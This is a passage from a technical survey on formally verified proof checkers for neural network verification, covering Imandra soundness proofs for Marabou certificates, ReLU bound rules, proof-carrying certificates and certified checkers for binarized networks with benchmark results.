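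The lemma for ReLU splits states that if a list x lies within the parent's bounds and satisfies f = ReLU(z) and f − z − aux = 0 for the three variables of the split, then x also lies within the bounds of the left or the right child. The proof has two cases.

Suppose z < 0. Then f = 0. The left child differs from the parent only in that the upper bound of z and both bounds of f are now 0. The values of z and f satisfy these new bounds. The other bounds are unchanged, and x still satisfies them, so x lies within the left child's bounds.

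Suppose instead that z ≥ 0. Then f = z, so aux = f − z = 0. The right child differs from the parent only in that the lower bound of z and both bounds of aux are now 0. Both z and aux satisfy these new bounds, so x lies within the right child's bounds, which completes the proof.

The case z ≥ 0 uses the equation f − z − aux = 0. Without it, aux could take any value within its bounds, and x might fit neither child. The split theorem on the slides by Desmartin and colleagues does not separately assume that the tableau contains this equation, so the theorem can only be true if the Imandra definition of a ReLU constraint includes the equation as well as f = ReLU(z). Any checker with auxiliary variables must either include the equation in its definition of a ReLU constraint or search the tableau for that row.

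The lemma in the paper also assumes that z, f and aux are three different variables. The slides omit this assumption. The result is true without it, but allowing two of the variables to be the same would add cases in which the checker updates the same entry twice.

In Imandra, the proof goes through the positions in the lists one by one. For the inactive phase, it considers the position of z, the position of f and all the others. It relies on two facts about the function that overwrites an entry: reading that entry afterwards returns the new value, and reading any other entry returns its unchanged value. The formalization defines "x lies within its bounds" as a chain of conditions joined by "and", because a statement about every index i would require Imandra to work out which i to use at each step.

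### A misprint in the published lemma

The ReLU lemma contains an error in the HTML edition of the paper on the publisher's website. For the active phase, the lemma sets the upper bound of z to 0, but the code sets the lower bound to 0. The paper's explanation of the code and the lemma's proof also use the lower bound, so this looks like a typo.

The printed lemma is false. In the running example with outputs in [1/2, 5] forbidden, the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1/2 gives z1 = z2 = f1 = f2 = y = 1/2, which violates the property. The left child sets the upper bound of z2 to 0, which excludes z2 = 1/2. Under the printed lemma, the right child has the same upper bound, so neither child contains this solution.

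A checker that updated its bounds this way would accept a false certificate for that query. The certificate would split on the second ReLU, with the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) at the inactive leaf and (0, 0, 1, 0, −2) at the active one. The inactive leaf gives −f1 + 2f2 − y, whose largest value is −1/2. The active leaf gives −f1 + 2z2 + 2aux2 − y. With the correct bounds, z2 can be as large as 1, so the upper bound of this expression is 2 − 1/2 = 3/2 and the leaf fails. With the printed bounds, z2 cannot exceed 0, so the upper bound is −1/2 and the leaf passes.

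Ordinary tests could easily miss such a bug. The genuine certificate for the original query, which forbids outputs in [3/2, 5], would still pass, because z2 cancels in the active leaf and its bounds make no difference. A proof attempt would expose the bug, because the lemma is false and can't be proved. Imandra can often also show why an attempt fails. Its documentation describes counterexamples as values that the user can run directly through the program. Here, the counterexample could be a solution such as the one with z2 = 1/2.

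Imandra also catches mistakes that OCaml's type checker misses. The lower and upper bounds are both lists of numbers, so a program that passes them to a function in the wrong order still compiles. If the bounds were swapped in the update function, the covering lemma would no longer be provable.

### Induction on the tree

Given that the leaf test is sound and the splits are covering, the soundness of the whole check follows by induction on the tree. For a single leaf, the theorem follows directly from the soundness of the leaf test. For a node with two subtrees, the induction hypothesis is that the theorem holds for each subtree with its updated bounds. If the checker accepts the node, it has accepted both subtrees, so neither child has a solution. Any solution of the parent would also be a solution of one of the children, because the split is covering and the tableau and ReLU constraints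 are the same in the parent and both children. Therefore, the parent has no solution.

We can make the same argument by following a single solution down the tree. In the query that forbids outputs in [1/2, 5], the input (0, 1) is a violation with z2 = 1. If a certificate splits on the second ReLU, this solution lies in the active subtree. If that subtree then splits x1 at 1/2, the solution lies in the half with x1 ≤ 1/2. After any number of valid splits, the solution still lies in some leaf. No vector can pass the test at that leaf, because the equations have a solution within the bounds, so every certificate for this query must fail.

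The theorem has to cover all bounds for the induction to work, because the bounds at the next level of the tree differ from the root's. The proof uses functional induction, which follows a function's own recursive calls with whatever arguments the function passes to them. Imandra derived the induction scheme automatically from the definition of check_tree.

The formal proof also has to establish facts that a written proof leaves out. One lemma shows that updating the bounds preserves the dimensions of the query, so the theorem's conditions still hold one level down. Another shows that if the checker accepts a parent, it also accepts the parent's children. Desmartin and colleagues had to direct Imandra to both lemmas explicitly.

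### Working with Imandra

In Imandra's subset of OCaml, functions always return the same result for the same arguments, as mathematical functions do. Imandra proves theorems about them by combining the techniques of SMT solvers with support for recursion and induction.

For inductive proofs, Imandra uses the waterfall, a method that Robert Boyer and J Moore developed in the 1970s and that the prover ACL2 also uses. It first tries to simplify the goal using definitions and known lemmas. If that does not prove the goal, it tries other techniques, such as generalising the statement, and looks for a suitable induction. The resulting goals go through the same process.

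When the waterfall gets stuck, the user usually has to supply a missing lemma. The proof of the polynomial Farkas lemma shows how this works. Desmartin and colleagues first proved two lemmas about the weighted sum of polynomials in a certificate:

- If the certificate passes the check, the sum is negative for every x.
- If x solves the system, the sum is at least 0.

These two facts are the two halves of the short proof given earlier. The main lemma then needs only three instructions: use the first fact, use the second, and let Imandra finish automatically. Imandra's record of the proof is longer than the instructions because it includes the goal and the rules used to prove it.

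The user can also stop Imandra from expanding particular definitions. For the soundness theorem, the authors did this for several, including those of check_tree and the function that updates the bounds. Expanding them would replace short terms with long ones, and lemmas about the short terms might then no longer match.

The polynomial Farkas lemma and its auxiliary lemmas take up nearly 200 lines, several times the combined length of check_tree and the 10-line function that updates the bounds. Lines of code are only a rough measure of effort. The authors also count the auxiliary lemmas behind each result, because users guide Imandra mainly by supplying lemmas.

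They call Imandra ideal for this kind of work because of its automation and its ability to run the verified program efficiently. They describe this view as anecdotal and add that other provers could in principle support the same proof. Passmore, one of the authors, works for the company that makes Imandra, and the company sponsored Desmartin's doctoral studies. Nobody can say how much effort Imandra saved without doing the same proof in another prover.

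Proving theorems about the checker and running it are separate activities. In the code repository for *Imarabou* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the proofs are in separate files, which a user loads only to re-check them. To check a certificate, the user runs the checker in Imandra's program mode, which executes the code, or builds a standalone OCaml program from it. Imandra's logic mode, in which it reasons about functions, cannot currently process an individual certificate. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because their theorem already covers all certificates. A verdict is therefore the output of a program with a proven property, not a new theorem that Imandra has proved about the network.

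### From separate lemmas to a complete theorem

The complete proof came after the May 2024 preprint by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, which certified only the core of the checker, though its title might suggest more. They proved that a valid contradiction vector leads to the multipliers that the Farkas lemma requires. Separately, they proved that ReLU splits are covering, along with some lemmas about the ReLU bound rules. They left the soundness of the whole algorithm for future work.

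The missing theorem matters because the checker can be wrong even if the lemmas it relies on are true. Suppose a programmer copied the first recursive call in check_tree and forgot to change "left" to "right", so the checker examined the left subtree twice and never examined the right one. The Farkas lemma and the lemma that the two children cover the parent would still be true. But for the query that forbids outputs in [1/2, 5], the checker would accept a certificate with a valid inactive leaf and arbitrary numbers in the active leaf, even though the input (0, 1) violates the property.

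The 2025 paper closes this gap by proving a theorem about the function that calls all the parts. If the code contained the copying mistake, the induction would fail because acceptance of the parent would no longer imply acceptance of the right child. The two versions have almost the same title, and the 2025 one is the version to cite for the soundness theorem. That theorem covers the basic algorithm, which uses only case splits and contradiction vectors. Desmartin and colleagues have also implemented the ReLU bound rules in Imandra but have not yet extended the soundness theorem to them.

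## Adding the bound rules that larger proofs use

The basic checker uses a ReLU constraint only when the certificate splits on it. Marabou also uses these constraints between splits, to derive a bound on one variable of a ReLU from a bound on another. Such a step can fix the phase of a ReLU, so the verifier never has to split on it. Desmartin and colleagues call these steps theory lemmas and consider them key to verifying larger networks, because every split can double the remaining work. The 2025 soundness theorem does not cover theory lemmas, and the team switched them off in Marabou for its experiments.

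### A root that closes without a split

Suppose the running example restricts x2 to [0, 1/4] but leaves every other bound unchanged, including f2 ≤ 1. Any single-variable split creates the same situation. The query still forbids y in [3/2, 5].

Row 3 alone does not refute this query, since its leaf sum is 2·1 − 3/2 = 1/2. No other vector works either, because the spurious solution of the linear relaxation, in which x2 = 0 and f2 = 1, still satisfies all the equations and bounds.

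One ReLU step removes it. By row 2, z2 = x2 − x1, which is at most 1/4. The ReLU of a number that is at most 1/4 is itself at most 1/4, so f2 ≤ 1/4. With this bound, row 3 gives

S = −0 + 2·(1/4) − 3/2 = −1

and the root closes without a split. The certificate is a single leaf with the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and one bound step:

```
ReLU:          (z2, f2, aux2)
first bound:   z2 ≤ 1/4, proved by the vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
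rule:          an upper bound on z is also an upper bound on f
bound gained:  f2 ≤ 1/4
```

Like a contradiction vector, the vector w in a bound step has one coefficient per tableau row, but it proves a bound. To check an upper bound on a variable v, the checker computes wᵀA, adds 1 to the coefficient of v, and finds the largest value of the resulting expression within the current bounds. Every solution satisfies A·x = 0, so this expression equals v at every solution. In the example, row 2 is −x1 + x2 − z2, and adding z2 leaves x2 − x1, whose largest value is 1/4. For a lower bound, the checker finds the smallest value instead. If the first bound is already in the list of bounds, the zero vector is enough.

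This form goes back to the 2022 paper by Isac and colleagues. A vector can only justify what follows from linear equations and bounds, so they stored ReLU steps separately and let later vectors start from the bounds gained in those steps. The term "ground bound" has different meanings in the papers. In 2022, it meant any bound that vectors could start from, whether from the query, a split or an earlier ReLU step. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues use it for the first bound of a step and call the bound gained the "learned bound".

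The basic checker can also confirm this query, but it needs a larger certificate. Splitting on the second ReLU with the vectors (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0, −2) gives leaf sums of −3/2 and −1. Replacing a bound step with a split adds little to the certificate at a leaf, but it adds much more above a large subtree because each phase needs its own copy of that subtree. Replacing n steps this way can multiply the subtree's size by up to 2ⁿ.

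### The rules for a ReLU

The verifier and the checker must agree in advance on which rules a certificate may use. The 2024 preprint by Desmartin and colleagues has eight for ReLUs. For f = ReLU(z) and aux = f − z, with c as the bound that the vector proves, the rules are:

| First bound | Bound gained | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| z ≤ c, with c > 0 | f ≤ c | f is either 0 or z, and neither exceeds c |
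| z ≤ c, with c ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | The ReLU is inactive |
| z ≥ c, with c ≥ 0 | aux ≤ 0 | The ReLU is active, so f = z |
| z ≥ c, with c < 0 | aux ≤ −c | aux is either 0 or −z, and neither exceeds −c |
| f ≤ c | z ≤ c | z is never greater than f |
| f ≥ c, with c > 0 | aux ≤ 0 | Only an active ReLU has a positive output |
| aux ≤ c | z ≥ −c | aux is never less than −z |
| aux ≥ c, with c > 0 | f ≤ 0 | aux is positive only when the ReLU is inactive |

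The 2022 paper's example was the rule from f ≤ c to z ≤ c. If z and f both have the upper bound 7 and the verifier then finds f ≤ 5, it can also conclude z ≤ 5. With auxiliary variables, this no longer needs a special rule, because the tableau contains f − z − aux = 0 and aux is at least 0, so a vector can prove z = f − aux ≤ 5. The rule from aux ≤ c to z ≥ −c is also a linear consequence, given f ≥ 0. The other six rules depend on the ReLU constraint. A developer who wants to verify as few rules as possible could therefore drop these two and have the verifier write vectors instead.

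The rules also tighten some of the loose hidden bounds in the running example. Since z1 ≥ 0, the third rule lowers aux1's upper bound from 3 to 0, and since z2 ≥ −1, the fourth lowers aux2's from 2 to 1. The rules still cannot close the original query, in which x2 goes up to 1. The spurious solution, with aux1 = 0, aux2 = 1 and f2 = 1, satisfies every bound they can derive, so the certificate still needs its split.

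Two of the conditions in the table must be strict. Every ReLU output satisfies f ≥ 0, so if the sixth rule allowed c = 0, the checker could declare any ReLU active. It would then exclude real runs of the network, such as the input (1, 0), where z2 = −1 and aux2 = 1. The last rule would have the same problem, since aux ≥ 0 also always holds. Exact arithmetic therefore matters more here than in an ordinary leaf test. If rounding turns a lower bound of 0 into 10⁻¹⁷, a floating-point checker will apply the sixth rule and lower the upper bound of aux to 0, so a tiny rounding error can cause a large error in that bound.

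### What the checker must test

A split divides the solutions between two subtrees, whereas a bound step has only one query after it, so it must keep every solution. The lemma that a prover needs is:

```
for all A, u, l, C, x and every bound step:
    if   the checker accepts the step for (A, u, l, C)
    and  x is a solution of (A, u, l, C)
    then x is a solution of (A, u', l', C)
```

Here u' and l' are the bounds after the step. The proof has three parts. First, x satisfies the equations and the current bounds, so the vector guarantees that x satisfies the first bound. Second, x satisfies the ReLU constraint, so the rule guarantees that x satisfies the new bound. Third, the step changes only one entry of u or l, so x still satisfies the other bounds. Applying the lemma once per step extends the result to a list of steps, and the induction on the tree can then continue with the tighter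 bounds.

The checker has to enforce the lemma's conditions when it runs, because leaving out any of the following tests would let a forger get a false claim accepted. In the SAT version of the running example, which forbids y in [1/2, 5], x2 again ranges over [0, 1], and the violating input (0, 1) gives z2 = f2 = y = 1.

**The ReLU must exist.** As with splits, the checker has to look up each step's triple in the query's list of constraints. Otherwise, a forger could write a step for the triple (z2, f2, y), as if y were the auxiliary variable of the second ReLU. Since y ≥ 1/2, the last rule would give f2 ≤ 0, and row 3 would close the root at −1/2.

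**The first bound must follow from bounds that are valid at that node.** In the inactive phase of the second ReLU, z2 ≤ 0, so f2 ≤ 0. If the checker carried that bound into the active phase, row 3 would close the active leaf as well. The existing design prevents this because each recursive call has its own copy of the bounds.

**The steps must be applied in order.** Suppose one step derives z2 ≤ 1/8 from f2 ≤ 1/8, and the next derives f2 ≤ 1/8 from z2 ≤ 1/8. Each bound follows from the other, but both are false for the input (0, 1). A checker that tested each step against the full list of derived bounds would accept both, and row 3 would close the root at 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. A checker that applies the steps in order rejects the first one, because the upper bound of f2 is still 1 at that point. Isac and colleagues avoid such cycles when analysing which steps a proof needs by numbering the steps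 chronologically and letting each depend only on those with lower numbers.

The checker must also confirm that the named rule produces the stated bound. Rounding in the verifier can cause false rejections here. If the vector proves only z2 ≤ 0.2500001 but the certificate records f2 ≤ 0.25, an exact checker must reject the step. One remedy is for the checker to ignore the recorded number, compute the first bound from the vector and apply the rule itself. It would then continue with f2 ≤ 0.2500001, and the root would still close with a sum just above −1. This doesn't help when rounding has pushed a bound across a strict condition, because the rule then doesn't apply.

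### What exists in Imandra

In the 2024 preprint, Desmartin and colleagues described the form of a bound step and the checker's tests for it, and proved a separate lemma in Imandra for each ReLU rule. These lemmas correspond to the second part of the proof above. Two of the printed lemmas (20 and 25) give a lower bound on the auxiliary variable where the rule needs an upper one, so it is safer to compare the rules with the definition of a ReLU before copying them from the preprint.

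The checking function that Desmartin and colleagues published in 2025 does not yet apply the rules, although they had implemented them. Its data type includes a list of bound steps at every node, but the function never uses the list. This is safe because looser bounds can only make the checker reject more certificates. But Marabou computes its vectors assuming that the bounds gained from these steps hold, so a certificate that relies on them will often fail. In the running example with x2 ≤ 1/4, the published function would ignore the step, get a sum of 1/2 at the root and reject a correct certificate.

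Three things remain to be proved. A vector that passes the test must guarantee its bound, a list of steps must preserve all solutions and the dimensions of the query, and the main induction must still work when each node may first tighten its bounds. Each looks easier to prove than the existing theorem. The first is close to the Farkas lemma, and the third adds one case to an induction already proved in Imandra. Desmartin and colleagues still listed support for certificate optimisations as future work in the slides for their October 2025 conference talk.

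### Certificates that prove a bound

The vector in a bound step is an example of a more general object. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that verifiers for piecewise-linear (PWL) networks should justify every deduction with rational multipliers that a checker can test exactly. The proposal writes all constraints as inequalities M·v ≤ b and defines two kinds of certificate. Both are lists y of nonnegative rational numbers, one per inequality:

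| Certificate | What it proves | Conditions besides y ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasibility | M·v ≤ b has no solution | yᵀM = 0 and yᵀb < 0 |
| Entailment | Every solution satisfies c·v ≤ t | yᵀM = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ t |

An entailment certificate is sound because c·v = yᵀM·v ≤ yᵀb ≤ t for every solution v. For example, z2 + x1 − x2 ≤ 0 (half of row 2), −x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 1/4, each with a multiplier of 1, add up to the bound z2 ≤ 1/4. An infeasibility certificate is the special case in which c is 0 and t is negative, because it proves the impossible statement 0 ≤ t. A new checker could therefore use one function and one soundness lemma for both leaves and bounds.

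Entailment certificates can also prove inequalities between several variables, while a Marabou bound step always concerns a single variable. By themselves, however, they prove only linear consequences, so the ReLU has to come in some other way. Gokavarapu uses the convex hull of the ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains its graph between two bounds. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper edge of that region is

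f ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

This inequality is stronger than the bound rules. In the original running example, z2 lies in [−1, 1], so f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2 and 2f2 ≤ x2 − x1 + 1. Row 4 and aux1 ≥ 0 give f1 ≥ 2x1 + x2. Therefore y = 2f2 − f1 ≤ 1 − 3x1 ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 3/2, so the query closes at the root instead of needing a split as it did in Marabou's format.

A checker that accepts such inequalities needs a lemma that they hold for every ReLU whose input lies between the two bounds. The proof is short because the ReLU is convex and the line meets its graph at both bounds. The format needs a larger change, because the inequality relates two variables and so must be a new row instead of an entry in a list of bounds.

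Gokavarapu also shows that an infeasible system with n variables always has a certificate with at most n + 1 nonzero multipliers, which limits how much a proof has to store. The paper supports its checker design with checking algorithms, written proofs and worked examples, but a developer would still have to carry out the proofs in a theorem prover.

### Other activation functions

The Farkas part of the soundness proof does not involve ReLUs. To support another activation function, a developer has to define its constraint, prove that its splits cover all cases and prove any bound rules. This works for piecewise-linear functions, which consist of finitely many linear pieces. Desmartin and colleagues expect max-pooling and sign to be relatively straightforward, and Isac and colleagues also mention the absolute value.

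Max-pooling returns the largest of several values. For m = max(a, b), the cases are m = a and m = b. With auxiliary variables for m − a and m − b, the checker could select a case by setting one of them to 0. One bound rule is that m cannot exceed the larger of the upper bounds of a and b. A window of four values has four cases, but a node in the Imandra data type has exactly two children, so a developer would have to nest the splits or change the type.

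The sign function returns 1 when its input z is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Its two cases cover every input, but the checker's bounds can express only z ≤ 0, not z < 0. The negative case therefore includes the impossible combination of z = 0 with output −1. This does not affect soundness, but it can prevent the checker from closing a query whose only apparent solution is that combination.

Smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh are harder because no finite number of splits makes them linear. Verifiers instead enclose the curve between straight lines, but Marabou does not currently produce proofs that these lines are valid. Some lines are easy to justify, such as tanh(z) ≤ z for z ≥ 0. A tighter line usually depends on values such as tanh(1), which is irrational, so exact rational arithmetic cannot represent it. The checker would need rational bounds on such values and a proof that the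 curve stays on the correct side of the line throughout the interval. Once it accepted a line as an inequality, the linear part of the check would work as before.

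## Checkers in CakeML and Isabelle/HOL

In a binarized neural network, every neuron returns only 0 or 1, so a checker needs no arithmetic on real numbers, and a certificate can use propositional logic instead of linear equations. These networks take little memory and run quickly, which makes them attractive for small devices. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents two verified checkers for them. The first, cake_xlrup-BNN, confirms that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. The second, CertCheck-BNN, confirms an estimate of the number of adversarial inputs, which are slightly changed inputs that do alter the answer. Isabelle/HOL has most of the parts needed for a checker for ReLU networks, but no complete checker yet.

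### From a neuron to a count

A binarized neuron has weights of 1 or −1 and a whole-number bias b. It returns 1 exactly when w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b ≥ 0. Take a neuron with the weights 1, −1 and 1, the bias −1 and the output x4. Then x4 is 1 exactly when x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0. If ¬x2 stands for 1 − x2, the negation of x2, this becomes the constraint that Yang and colleagues use as their example:

x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 2 exactly when x4

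A literal is a variable or its negation, so this neuron returns 1 when at least two of its three literals are true. Every binarized neuron can take this form, called a conditional cardinality constraint. Each negative weight becomes a negated literal, and the threshold is the number of negative weights minus the bias.

The safety property also involves a count. A network is ε-robust at an input if flipping at most ε of the input's bits never changes the output. As with Marabou, the solver searches for a violation, so UNSAT means the network is robust at that input. All the numbers are integers, so a checker never has to determine whether a sum is just above or just below zero.

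### Why translating neurons into clauses makes proofs long

SAT solvers, the standard programs for propositional logic, usually work with clauses, which are lists of literals where at least one must be true. The example neuron needs six clauses. If x4 is true, at most one of the three literals can be false, so every pair must contain a true one. This gives three clauses, such as ¬x4 ∨ x1 ∨ ¬x2. If x4 is false, every pair must contain a false literal, which gives three more, such as x4 ∨ ¬x1 ∨ x2.

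This direct translation is infeasible for larger neurons. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. Practical encodings add helper variables, for instance to keep running totals, so the number of clauses per neuron grows only linearly with the number of inputs. Even so, Yang and colleagues note that a network with a few hundred neurons can produce a formula with millions of variables and clauses.

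The translation also makes the proofs longer. Concluding that a neuron returns 1 because two literals are true takes one step when reasoning about the neuron directly, but it becomes a chain of steps through the helper variables, and the checker has to check each one.

An earlier solver, MiniSatCS by Jia and Rinard, avoided the translation by reasoning about the neurons directly. It could not produce proofs because the standard proof formats have no step for this reasoning. Yang and colleagues kept the direct reasoning and extended the proof format and the checker to support it.

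### A proof with native steps

The paper illustrates the format with a small formula. It contains the example neuron and three clauses:

1. x1 ∨ ¬x2
2. ¬x1 ∨ x3
3. ¬x4

It also contains an XOR constraint, which requires an odd number of x1, ¬x2 and ¬x3 to be true. No assignment satisfies all of this, and the proof shows it in seven steps:

| Step | Derived clause | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 | The neuron and clause 3 |
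| 5 | x2 ∨ ¬x3 | The neuron and clause 3 |
| 6 | ¬x3 | Clauses 4, 1 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬x1 | Clauses 6 and 2 |
| 8 | ¬x2 | Clauses 7 and 1 |
| 9 | x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 | The XOR constraint |
| 10 | The empty clause | Clauses 6, 7, 8 and 9 |

To check step 4, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, so x1 and x3 are both true. Clause 3 makes x4 false, but two of the neuron's literals are true, so x4 would have to be true. This contradiction confirms the step. If a forger wrote ¬x1 instead of ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3, the checker would assume only that x1 is true. One true literal is compatible with x4 being false, so the checker would find no contradiction and reject the step.

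The same test works for a neuron with n literals and threshold k. There is a contradiction if the output is false and at least k literals are true, or if the output is true and at least n − k + 1 literals are false. The checker stores a neuron's literals as a row of bits and counts them. Neurons in one layer usually have consecutive variable numbers, so the row only has to cover the range the neuron uses instead of every variable in the formula.

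The steps that use only clauses follow the same pattern, known as reverse unit propagation. For step 6, the checker assumes that x3 is true. Clause 4 then makes x1 false, clause 1 makes x2 false, and clause 5 makes x2 true, which is a contradiction.

Every solution of the formula must satisfy each derived clause. The last derived clause is empty, so it has no literal that could be true and nothing can satisfy it. The formula therefore has no solution. This soundness argument is close to the one for Marabou's bound steps, which must also preserve every solution. The formats differ mainly in that Marabou's certificate is a tree of cases, while this one is a flat list of clauses that hold in all cases.

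### The checker cake_xlrup-BNN

Three programs take part in certifying an UNSAT answer. The solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, writes a proof that omits some of the reasons for its steps, such as which earlier clauses imply a step. A converter, FRAT-xor-bnn, fills these in, and cake_xlrup-BNN checks the completed proof. The solver and converter are unverified, but an error in either can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects. Developers could use the same arrangement for Marabou. An unverified converter could pass every leaf with a faulty contradiction vector to an exact solver and write the corrected vector into the proof file before the verified checker reads it.

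The solver records a deduction about a neuron only when it analyses a conflict and finds that the deduction matters. It keeps each derived clause as short as possible. If five literals are true and the threshold is three, the clause mentions only three of them.

Yang and colleagues also had to switch off two of the solver's techniques because the proof format cannot justify them. One replaces a variable inside a neuron's constraint with an equivalent variable. The other uses neurons while shortening existing clauses. Desmartin and colleagues made the same kind of compromise by switching off Marabou's ReLU bound rules for their experiments.

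The checker is written in CakeML, a functional programming language whose developers proved its compiler correct in the theorem prover HOL4. The checker's soundness proof is also in HOL4, and because the compiler is verified, the result applies to the machine code that runs. In substance, the theorem is that if the program reports a formula as unsatisfiable, then no assignment satisfies all its clauses, XOR constraints and neurons. Yang and colleagues describe this result in words but do not print the formal statement. Anyone relying on the theorem would need to read the statement in the code repository, especially how it treats reading the formula from a file.

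### A solver bug that the certificates exposed

The certificates in this project exposed a bug, whereas the bugs in Marabou and α,β-CROWN described earlier were found through planted violations and competition results.

For each neuron, CryptoMiniSat-BNN counts how many literals are true and how many are undecided. When the neuron's output is false, it rewrites the constraint in the form "at least k literals are true". For the example neuron, "fewer than two of x1, ¬x2 and x3" becomes "at least two of ¬x1, x2 and ¬x3". The solver negated the literals correctly but did not update the list that determines how an assignment changes the counts, so it drew false conclusions from neurons.

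Suppose x4 is false and the solver sets x1 to 0. This makes ¬x1 true, so only one of the other two literals has to be true. A solver with the old list would count ¬x1 as false and force x2 to 1. It would then miss the assignment in which x1, x2 and x3 are all 0, which is a legitimate run of the neuron, and might report UNSAT for a satisfiable formula.

The proof of such an answer would contain the clause x1 ∨ x2. To check it, cake_xlrup-BNN would assume that x1 and x2 are both 0. Only one literal of the neuron, ¬x2, is then true, so there is no contradiction and the step fails.

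Yang and colleagues found the error when they ran benchmarks through the unfinished pipeline, and they report that it would have been hard to find with conventional testing. They don't say whether it ever produced a wrong final answer. The error is still better evidence for the value of certificates than the earlier bugs, because those occurred on networks without certificates.

### What a certified count promises

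Most trained networks have some adversarial inputs, so a result of "not robust" is often unsurprising. Knowing how many inputs in the region are adversarial is more informative. Counting them one by one takes too long, so Yang and colleagues estimate the number with the ApproxMC algorithm.

ApproxMC adds random XOR constraints to the formula. Each constraint requires the number of true variables in a random subset to be odd or to be even, and on average it removes half of the solutions. The algorithm keeps adding constraints until few enough solutions remain to list them. If n solutions remain after m constraints, it estimates that the original formula has n·2ᵐ solutions.

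The example neuron returns 1 for four of its eight inputs (x1, x2, x3): 100, 101, 001 and 111. If the random constraint requires exactly one of x1 and x2 to be true, the inputs 100 and 101 remain, and the estimate is 2·2 = 4, which is correct. If the constraint requires x1 to be 0, only 001 remains and the estimate is 2. The real algorithm would list all four solutions instead of estimating. With larger numbers, it stops adding constraints while many solutions remain, and it repeats the process, so a single unlucky constraint matters less.

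The user chooses a tolerance ε (unrelated to the number of flipped bits) and a parameter δ that sets the confidence. Let c be the estimate and S the true number of solutions. The theorem for ApproxMC-BNN, the version that handles neurons directly, is

Pr[ S/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)·S ] ≥ 1 − δ

The experiments used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. With these settings, a certified count of 900 means that the true number lies between 500 and 1,620, unless the random constraints produced an estimate outside the allowed range, which happens in at most one run in five. This guarantee is weaker than that of a certified UNSAT answer, because a certified count can be outside its range even if every program worked correctly. A false UNSAT certificate never passes if the soundness theorem holds and the program runs as intended.

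The probability in the theorem is over the random choice of the XOR constraints, which the theorem assumes are determined by fair random bits, independently of the formula's solutions. A checker can confirm what follows from the constraints, but it cannot determine from them alone how they were chosen. An adversary could run the counter with a thousand random seeds and publish the run with the lowest count. The certificate would pass, but the stated confidence would no longer apply. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the check as establishing correct execution "modulo randomness". A user who doesn't trust the provider of a count should supply the random seed, but only after the network and the property are fixed.

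### The checker CertCheck-BNN

The certificate for a count records how many XOR constraints the counter used and which solutions remained. CertCheck-BNN tests each listed solution by substituting it into the formula. It must also confirm that the list is complete, because a missing solution would make the estimate too low. To do this, it excludes the listed solutions and uses CryptoMiniSat-BNN to prove that no others exist, and cake_xlrup-BNN checks that proof. In the example with 100 and 101, a certificate that listed only 100 would fail because 101 also satisfies the formula.

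The proofs for CertCheck-BNN are in Isabelle/HOL. An earlier formalisation had proved ApproxMC's guarantee for any kind of Boolean constraint, given a definition of its solutions. So Yang and colleagues only had to define formulas with neurons and apply the general theorems to them. This gave them both a formal version of the probability statement above and the checker's functions, which Isabelle's code generator turns into an ordinary program.

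A certified count depends on theorems in two provers. Isabelle/HOL covers the counting argument, and HOL4 covers the UNSAT proofs within it. Neither prover has checked that the two statements fit together, so a user has to compare them.

### Results on the robustness benchmark

The experiments used an existing benchmark of 960 robustness queries for binarized networks of various sizes. Only 125 are UNSAT. The other 835 have at least one adversarial input, which is why counting adversarial inputs is useful here. Each program had 500 seconds per UNSAT query and 5,000 seconds per count.

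For the UNSAT queries, Yang and colleagues compared their tools with two alternatives. One translates the neurons into clauses, and the other uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over weighted sums of literals and can express a neuron in two lines. For counting, they compared their tools with the clause-based version of their own pipeline.

| Task | Representation | Programs | Answered | Certified |
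|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 UNSAT queries | Clauses | CaDiCaL, cake_lpr | 77 | 77 |
| | Pseudo-Boolean | RoundingSat, VeriPB | 123 | 67 |
| | Native neurons | CryptoMiniSat-BNN, cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 |
| 960 counts | Clauses | ApproxMCCert, CertCheck | 663 | 41 |
| | Native neurons | ApproxMCCert-BNN, CertCheck-BNN | 832 | 827 |

The native approach certified 99% of the UNSAT queries, while the clause-based approach, the better of the two alternatives, certified 62%. For counts, the figures were 86% and 4%. In total solving and checking time, the native approach was 9 times as fast as the clause-based tools and 18 times as fast as the pseudo-Boolean tools on UNSAT queries, and 218 times as fast on counts.

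These speedups cover only the instances that both sides certified, so the factor of 218 comes from at most 41 of the 960 counts, those easy enough for the clause-based tools to certify. The difference in coverage is more reliable than the speedups.

The alternatives fail at different stages. CaDiCaL often ran out of time before it found an answer, but cake_lpr confirmed every proof CaDiCaL wrote. RoundingSat answered nearly everything, but VeriPB could not check 56 of its proofs in time. Yang and colleagues also ran an unverified VeriPB checker, although a formally verified one exists. The clause-based counts mostly fail because their certificates are too large. Each listed solution has to include a value for every helper variable, and there are enormous numbers of these variables. A developer who looks only at solving times would miss both the proof-checking timeouts and the certificate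 sizes.

Producing certificates slightly reduced the number of instances the native counter finished, from 868 to 832 out of 960. This was still more than the 816 finished by the best uncertified competitor, a pseudo-Boolean counter, though the comparison isn't exact because the uncertified counters had a lower memory limit. All these results come from a single benchmark. Yang and colleagues describe earlier logic-based methods as limited to toy networks with hundreds of neurons, while verifiers based on bound propagation handle much larger ones.

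### The state of ReLU checkers in Isabelle/HOL

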